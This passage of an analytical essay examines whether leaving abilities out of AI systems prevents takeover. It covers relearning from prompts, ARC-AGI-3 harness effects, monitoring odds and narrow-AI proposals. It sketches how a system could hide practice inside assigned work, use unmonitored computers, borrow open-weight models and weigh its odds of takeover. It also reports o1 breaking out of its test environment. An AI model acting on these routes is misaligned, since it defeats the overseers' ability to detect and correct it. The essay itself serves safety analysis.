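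O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained without hazardous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models had resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, but with the abstract in the prompt they performed well, as the unfiltered model did.

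The test was deliberately easy, since the answer was always in the passage. A model that can find a fact in an abstract may still be unable to combine fifty papers into a working experiment. But many steps in a real project mainly involve looking something up.

O'Brien and colleagues found a partial defence in circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Filtered models with this extra training resisted answering the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the researchers retrained the models on hazardous text and also supplied the abstracts, none of the defences held.

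A model with a search engine can look up text that was left out of its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, lists this among the limits on what training alone can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person with the same search engine could have found the information without the model's help. That is somewhat reassuring about human misuse but not about takeover, because in a takeover the system would be looking things up for itself.

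The same weakness could be useful to a developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge and give it a database on the subject only when it works for trusted users. The company could later remove the database, which is much easier than making a model unlearn the knowledge.

It can be hard to tell whether a model learned something from its prompt or had already partly learned it in training. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from English web pages.

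*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model for which this is much less of a problem. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on text published before 1931, so it should have learned nothing about computer programming. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes how the researchers showed it a few example programs and then set it problems in Python. In one problem, they gave talkie a function that encodes a message by shifting letters along the alphabet, and asked it to write the function that decodes the message. A model can solve that problem by copying the example and reversing the shift, so success would show that it can pick up a new notation from its prompt, but would be weaker evidence that it can learn to program.

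### Working it out

Anthropic gives an example of Opus 5 using what it already knew to get around a missing ability. In a software engineering test, the model received a drawing of a machine part and had to write code to rebuild the part in FreeCAD, a 3D design program. The testers deliberately gave it no way to view the drawing.

An image file is still a list of numbers that record the colour of each dot. Opus 5 wrote its own image-analysis program to extract the shapes from those numbers, then used the shapes to reconstruct the whole part. It succeeded repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup did in five attempts.

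Opus 5 had probably learned about image analysis in training, since there is plenty of public writing on the subject, and it was already excellent at programming. It lacked a tool, so it built a replacement. This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to limit a system by taking tools away, but it doesn't show that a model could rebuild a whole field of knowledge from nothing.

Reasoning should restore a missing skill at hacking or strategy more easily than missing knowledge of biology. A model that understands how programs use memory could work out many of the tricks that attackers use, because those tricks follow from how computers work. But it can't deduce which mutation makes a particular virus spread faster, or which employee has the key to the server room, because someone has to observe these things. Knowledge of biology is also the kind that data filtering keeps out best.

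### Practising and keeping notes

ARC-AGI-3, a test that ARC Prize released in March 2026, measures how well an AI learns from experience. The AI plays turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions.

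At launch, ARC Prize scored an AI on each level like this:

score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)², up to a maximum of 1

The AI is compared with the second-best of ten first-time players. If it solves a level but takes twice as many actions as that player, it scores only 25%, so an AI with a low score may have learned slowly rather than failed to learn.

No leading model reached 1% at launch. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Opus 5 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines how much the model can remember from one move to the next.

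In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense the history of a long game. ARC Prize tested Astra in both, with different amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
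| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made far more difference than the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra at its lowest setting in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at its highest setting in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in about two months.

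OpenAI had already found that a lack of memory was lowering Sol's scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

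François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings of this kind as fair if every customer can use them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes them from software built specially for the test. That distinction matters here because a system learning a missing skill would have the general settings anyway, but nobody would have built it special software for that skill.

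Astra also learned quickly. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In a separate setup that let it run code, it built its own tools as it learned more about each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened.

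This is roughly how a system might learn a skill its developer had left out, but ARC Prize had published the format of the games before Opus 5 and Astra came out, so their developers could have trained them on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from a private set of puzzle games called Witness, where Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC Prize's games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show whether Anthropic did that.

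### Using someone else's skill

A system that can get help from people or other AI agents doesn't have to learn the missing skill itself. The shop agent Luna has already hired people, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents have worked together on a real break-in. But a system that hired people would have to trust them not to report it.

A system could also get a missing ability from another model, which is less likely than a human helper to go to the police. O'Brien and colleagues report that models with public weights tend to lag only six to twelve months behind the best private ones. If one company left hacking out of its model, that model might be able to download another that was nearly as good at hacking as last year's leaders. The first model would need a computer to run the second on and enough understanding to give it sensible instructions. Developers could close off this route only if those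 who publish their weights also left the ability out, and even then older models would remain in circulation.

Copies of one system could also help each other. Thousands of them could try different approaches, and when one found a method that worked, it could leave notes for the others.

### Why relearning can be slow

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are an unusually good place to learn. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A player sees the result of a mistake at once and can try again. A system that tried to break into a bank would learn much less from a failed attempt and might alert the bank's security staff.

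Skills that involve people are slow to practise. Suppose a new argument persuades 55% of people and the old one persuades 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a system would need to try each argument on about 1,600 people. Testing that many people in secret would be risky. But a chatbot with millions of users could run the test in an afternoon of ordinary conversations, if it could collect the results.

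Physical work has limits that intelligence can't remove. For example, a cell culture grows at the same speed however clever the experimenter is. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to put into words, so a model can't get all of it from text. The model could direct a human technician, but it would then depend on what the technician noticed and reported.

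Memory limits what a system can relearn, even for skills used entirely on a computer. In OpenAI's version of ARC-AGI-3, Sol could process 175,000 tokens at a time. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models with two passes through about 150 million tokens of hazardous biology text, nearly 900 times as much as Sol could process at once. A system can keep notes and search them, but access to information doesn't by itself provide expertise. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even training a model on a subject later may work less well than including it in pretraining.

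A system may also be bad at correcting its own mistakes. Correcting a flaw takes judgement, and the flaw may affect the judgement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives an extreme example:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

If a system is completely certain that the Earth is flat, it assigns infinite odds against a round Earth, and no evidence can reduce those odds. It could keep running experiments and only invent more elaborate explanations for the results.

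A false belief is easier to correct if the system holds it with less than complete certainty. If the system put the odds at a million to one in favour of a flat Earth, six independent observations that each favoured a round Earth by ten to one would make the odds even. A system that misjudges what its observations mean is harder to correct. The early version of Opus 5 that got stuck checking its own protein designs had this sort of trouble, since checking is supposed to be how a model catches its mistakes. Rathi and Radford's filtered model, which attributed botulism to bullying, gave no indication that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

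This argument is strongest where feedback is vague. A programmer with odd ideas about computers still learns that something is wrong when the program crashes, but a negotiator who misunderstands people may lose a deal and blame the other side. So if developers somehow managed to make a system a poor judge of people, it might remain one even while teaching itself to hack quite well.

### What the delay is worth

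If a capable system can eventually regain a missing ability, leaving the ability out mainly delays an attempted takeover. It also makes the attempt easier to notice. A system that can't hack, for example, would first have to search for instructions, write practice programs or find help, and each of these can leave a record.

Suppose that on each day of practice there is a chance q that someone notices. If the days are independent, the chance that someone notices within n days is:

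1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a system had a 2% chance of being discovered each day it practised, it would have about an 18% chance of being discovered if it needed 10 days and about an 87% chance if it needed 100. The 2% is made up, and the days wouldn't be independent, because if nobody is monitoring the computer where the system practises, 100 days there may be no riskier than one.

The practice might also look innocent if it resembled the model's assigned work. A model used to repair software could study security flaws all day without surprising anyone, while a model that did the company's accounts would look much stranger reading about viruses.

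Better memory makes the learning faster but also harder to monitor. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize could read Astra's notes, although Astra wrote some of them in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to move two parts of a puzzle. In the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that the harness preserved. OpenAI may have been able to see it, but an outside company using the model this way would have less to inspect.

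Developers can lengthen the delay by wiping a system's memory between jobs, restricting its access to the web, and keeping it away from its own weights and the computers that could retrain it. Each of these measures makes the system less useful for some work.

Developers can also make the ability harder to add back to the weights. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a model's pretraining data and, during pretraining, repeatedly adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way then needed further training on over 20 times as many tokens of such papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

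More computing power can shorten this delay. The retraining runs by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two processors. Twenty times as much training would take about two weeks on the same two processors, or about 17 hours if someone could split the work perfectly across forty. The method would do more to slow a system that had little computing power or couldn't find enough text. It hasn't been shown to stop a model from looking up the missing facts and using them in its context.

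The delay will probably shrink as models get better at learning. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 under ARC Prize's standard conditions rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. A missing skill that would have stopped a model in March might only have slowed one in September, at least if the skill can be practised on a computer.

How much the delay helps also depends on how quickly people can respond. If a company reviews its models' activity once a month, a system that needs a week to learn hacking may finish before anyone looks. A company that checks every day and can shut the system down would have several chances to do so during that week.

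## Could systems narrow enough to lack these abilities still be useful?

A system that can learn whatever a person can learn will not lack an ability for long. One way to avoid this is to build less general systems. A chess program will never learn to hack, but it is also too narrow to do a company's accounts. Several writers have proposed systems that are less general than a person but broader than a chess program. These would do much of the work people want from AI without giving any one system everything it needs for a takeover.

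### Many services instead of one system

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could do every kind of task without any single system doing them all. Companies would offer many AI services, each with a bounded job, such as translating text, designing a machine or reviewing another system's work. Other services would send each request to the right services and combine the results. Some services would build new ones, so the collection could grow to do almost any task far better than humans can.

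Drexler uses translation to show how a very capable service could stay safe. A translation system takes in a text, produces the same text in another language, and is then finished. Knowing psychology, history and chemistry would make it a better translator. But if its developers also want it to use little compute, training will tend to remove any computation that doesn't improve the translation. For the same reason, he expects the components of an AI development system to have no spare time to think about world domination.

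The information a service receives also limits what it can do. A service given no information about a subject, in training or in use, is limited to what it can infer, and nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Developers could also monitor which services a system uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use a service on cooking, but someone should investigate if it uses one on making nerve poisons.

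In this arrangement, no single service needs all the takeover-relevant abilities, and Drexler expects senior people to keep strategic decisions for themselves. The services together would still have all of these abilities, including AI research, which they need to build new services. People would lose little useful work, except where they wanted one system with an open-ended aim, such as an agent that independently makes money for its owner.

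Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, and AI has since become less like the collection he described. Companies now sell translation, programming and legal research from a single model. A model used only to translate customers' emails may still be able to exploit a browser. To restore the limits Drexler had in mind, developers would have to train separate models on separate material, or distil a small model for each job.

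### Systems that know nothing about people

A developer could instead let a system do many jobs but keep it ignorant of people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant recommend more research on such designs in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean whatever a system has learned about how people think, what they want and what they will approve of.

Their first reason is that a system's work is easier to check if the system knows nothing about the people checking it. They imagine an AI that designs public transport for a new city. If it knows only about transport, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. But an AI that also knows what inspectors like may have found a bad design that will please them, just as a student who studies past papers can pass a test without understanding the subject.

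Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the designs are good and inspectors pass 90% of the good ones. If they also pass 10% of the bad ones, a design that passes has a 90% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of inspectors lets 60% of its bad designs pass, that chance falls to 60%.

A system that had turned against people could also use its knowledge of them to predict which mistakes they would make, which loopholes they would overlook and how they would react to what it did. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system with an accurate model of people is very close to one that manipulates them.

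Under STEM AI, a related proposal from 2020, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use tools to inspect the model's internal workings and check that its processing was limited to those problems.

A system like this would be bad at persuasion, running organisations and any strategy that depends on guessing what an opponent will do. It would still be able to do engineering and technological research, including weapons research. It might also keep much of the skill needed for hacking, since finding software flaws requires understanding code rather than people, but it would struggle to trick an employee into giving up a password.

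People would have to do without AI for selling, teaching, managing and most of what they now use chatbots for. Narrow systems could still be very valuable for other work. Models trained on proteins instead of text can already predict the effects of mutations, and a much better system of that kind might help cure major diseases.

It is hard to keep all information about people out of a system. Transport networks are built for people, so even a description of a transport task reveals something about them. Abstract puzzles also reveal something about whoever wrote them. Users couldn't rely on a system without this information to understand what they meant, so they would have to specify the task exactly, and exact specifications usually leave out something the user cares about.

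Today's language models learn from human writing, so filtering a few subjects out of their training data would not stop them from learning to model people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to learn about people. They think developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because one that does needs to do it very well.

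Another drawback is that STEM AI could not help make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. It might therefore speed up the technology for building dangerous AI but not the work of controlling it. It could also design another model that is not restricted to STEM.

### Avoiding one combination of strengths

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) worries more about three properties combined in one system than about particular skills. The properties are autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (being good at those tasks), and he describes artificial general intelligence as a system high in all three. He wants governments to prevent systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three, and developers to build "Tool AI", which avoids the combination.

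The abilities a tool would lack depend on which property its developer gives up. A tool without generality, such as a superhuman protein designer, would lack most of the eight abilities listed at the start. A tool without high intelligence would be mediocre at all eight. A tool without autonomy could have all eight but need a person to approve each step.

That last kind would be the most useful but the least reassuring, because the person might approve a plan without understanding it. An impatient user could also replace the person with a short program that approves everything.

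Aguirre proposes that governments track the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and set hard limits on it. Chips could enforce some of these limits, and only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that AI needs. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while developers of more limited systems would get some legal protection.

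A limit on computing power can make a system slower or weaker overall, but it can't remove one ability, such as hacking, and leave others, such as protein design. The liability rules are better suited to removing a single ability, since they give companies a reason to choose which property to give up.

The main thing narrower systems couldn't do is replace human workers completely, which Aguirre doesn't want anyway. But he thinks AI companies do want this, because it would give them a share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output. Since he wrote, they have moved further towards the combination he wants to avoid, with general models that can complete software tasks that would take a person many hours.

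### A scientist that doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would go further and build AI that takes no actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes their design for a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain observations, and a second part uses those theories to answer questions. The system would be trained to explain the world, whereas today's chatbots are trained to imitate or please people.

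A Scientist AI would only answer questions, so it could not run a company, operate machinery or carry out a cyber attack. It would still have the knowledge behind those abilities. If it could explain software and people well enough to advance science, it could probably also explain how to break into software and persuade people. People could use it as a powerful research assistant, but not as an agent that writes programs overnight.

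Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Presumably it would predict the likely effects of an agent's next action, and something else would block the action if the risk was too high.

The problem with this design is that prediction is hard to separate from planning. A system can answer "What will happen if we build this dam?" with a prediction, but answering "What is the best way to prevent floods?" requires planning, because the system has to search through possible actions and compare their results. Developers could forbid questions like the second one, but users would want answers to them.

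*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan should make good use of everything the user controls, and the AI is among the most useful of those things. A system that looks for the best plan may therefore recommend one in which it acts as an agent. The user can refuse, but would then have to accept a plan that the system rates lower.

### Would people settle for tools?

A tool AI gives information and leaves people to act on it, as a navigation app suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that AI agents will be more intelligent than such tools and will outcompete them in the market.

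The market argument is that people are slow. If a person takes up a share h of the time a job needs, then however fast the AI becomes,

greatest possible speed-up = 1/h

If a person's work takes up half of the time a task needs, speeding up the rest can make the task at most 2 times faster, or at most 10 times faster if that work takes up a tenth. People can also make the results worse. When chess players first teamed up with computers, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

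Gwern's other argument is that acting helps a system learn and think. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a problem. Similarly, a doctor who can order tests will make better diagnoses than one who has to work from a fixed file. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so it should always do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

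The argument about speed is convincing for share trading and software work with hundreds of small steps, but much weaker for rare decisions. If a board of directors spends a day checking a plan that will take a year to carry out, the check adds less than 0.3% to the total time. Drexler likewise thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic planning. So there may be little disadvantage in keeping people in charge of strategy, one of the abilities a takeover would need most, even where it would be absurd to make them approve every line of code.

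The argument about intelligence has held up less well in one respect, because language models get much of their knowledge from predicting fixed collections of text, which involves no choice of action. People have still turned these models into agents. Within weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3 in 2020, someone had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it work on its own.

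Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. They also doubt that developers could get obedient tools just by deciding to, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working.

### When the pieces work together

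Even if every system is narrow, someone can combine several to get abilities that each one lacks. For example, training a planning system to lack hacking skills achieves little if it can use a separate system that hacks.

Drexler accepts much of this. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also expects somebody to build powerful general agents out of the services unless others prevent it.

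To solve this, Drexler proposes using the services to invent attacks and defences in simulation, putting the best defences in place well before they are needed, and watching for dangerous physical capabilities. Systems from different sources would check each other's work, and he thinks collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. OpenAI's agents did work together in large numbers to attack Hugging Face, but they came from one developer, and Drexler's checks depend on the systems being independent.

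Some people who work on preventing takeover call this wider approach "option control". An AI's options depend on its surroundings as well as its abilities, so people can reduce those options by leaving an ability out or by guarding whatever the AI might attack. One worry is that a superintelligent agent would find strategies that no human guard could foresee or recognise in time, so only another superintelligent agent could stop it.

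If that is true, somebody has to build a guard with many of the abilities people hoped to leave out, and the guard and the system it guards might then take over together. But it may not be true. Drexler's security services and Bengio's guardrail are both attempts to build a guard that is not an agent, though nobody has tested either against a system anywhere near that powerful.

Reducing a system's options could help even if some way to take over remained. A system that weighed its choices would attempt a takeover only if

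p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

Here p is the system's chance of success, and S, F and C are how much it values succeeding, failing and its best peaceful alternative. Suppose S is 100, F is −10 and C is 20. The system would then make the attempt only if p was above about 27%. If a missing ability cut p from 40% to 15%, the system would do better to cooperate.

People could also make cooperation more attractive, for example by giving the system some of what it values. Increasing C from 20 to 50 would raise the threshold to about 55%. All of this assumes that the system judges its chances accurately and that its developers have some idea of what it values, though they may not.

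### What restrictions cost defenders

Restricting a system's cybersecurity abilities makes it less useful to defenders, because they need many of the same skills as attackers. Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 5 let users search source code for flaws but block requests to write exploits. Blocking the search as well would prevent many repairs, whereas fewer honest users need a working exploit.

Some security teams do write exploits, however, to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix urgently and to check that the repair works. The filter also can't control who uses a flaw once the model has found it. Anyone can read the source code of open-source programs, so an attacker could ask Opus 5 to find a flaw in one and then write the exploit by hand or with another company's model.

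Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training may have had a similar effect to the filter. If that choice made the model weak at exploiting flaws, it mostly limited the half of the work that defenders need less.

Leaving an ability out of a model can hurt defenders more than filtering its use. Anthropic can switch off its filters for organisations it trusts, but that wouldn't give them a skill the model never learned. A developer would have to keep a second, more capable model for those users, as Anthropic does. The public model would be safer, but the developer would still have to worry about what the second model might do.

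### Rivals and customers

A company that restricts its models may lose business to one that doesn't. Gwern gives military drones as an example of competition weakening a restriction. American officials insisted that a person would always make the decision to fire. By 2019, according to Gwern, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose decisions people could examine only afterwards. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disasters can slow the spread of agents, but expects the competitive pressure never to go away.

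Aguirre's limits would address this problem by applying to every company at once. They would need international agreement to last, because a country that hadn't agreed could gain an advantage by ignoring them. Cheating would be harder as long as there are only a few chip makers.

Customers sometimes have their own reasons to want a less capable system. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, observes that people are often easier to trust because of what they can't do. Babysitters, and perhaps parents, would prefer a child who can't pick locks. Similarly, a business might prefer a human accountant to a brilliant AI if it could be sure that the human, but not the AI, was unable to hack its accounts.

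This gives companies a reason to sell restricted models, but only if buyers can tell that the ability is missing. The incentive is strongest when the buyer is the likely victim. A firm would bear the loss if its AI accountant emptied its bank account, but everyone would bear the loss if the AI helped to take over the world, so no single customer has much reason to pay extra to prevent that.

Opus 5 gives some idea of how a restricted model can compete. It nearly matched Fable 5 on a programming test at half the price, so a customer who wanted ordinary software would have lost very little by choosing it. This comparison doesn't show how many customers wanted the missing skill and went elsewhere, or whether the others knew or cared about the restriction.

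Most companies also have little need for exploits, so this was probably one of the easiest restrictions to accept. Planning and persuasion would be much harder to give up. Even a milder change may cost money, as suggested by Opus 4.8's lower earnings in the vending machine simulation.

### A different restriction for each job

One suggestion is for developers to decide for each job how much ability to give up for safety. A less capable AI would be better for running nuclear missile silos, where extra intelligence adds little and bad behaviour could be catastrophic. An extremely capable AI whose reasoning nobody can follow might be fine for proving theorems, because a simple program can check each proof.

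Systems that lack many of these abilities could still do a lot of jobs. An AI that does a company's accounts doesn't need to write exploits or do AI research, and one that designs proteins doesn't need to persuade people. Developers could train a model for each job without the skills it doesn't need, and also block its access to unnecessary computers. But training a separate model for every job would be expensive, so companies would be tempted to use one general model and rely on filters.

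Removing abilities works least well for the most ambitious jobs. An AI that runs a large corporation needs to plan, persuade and organise. An AI that does research for its developer needs planning and engineering skills, and may have access to the next model's weights. The developer could train both without the ability to write exploits and have people approve their major decisions, but if it removed much more, they couldn't do the work.
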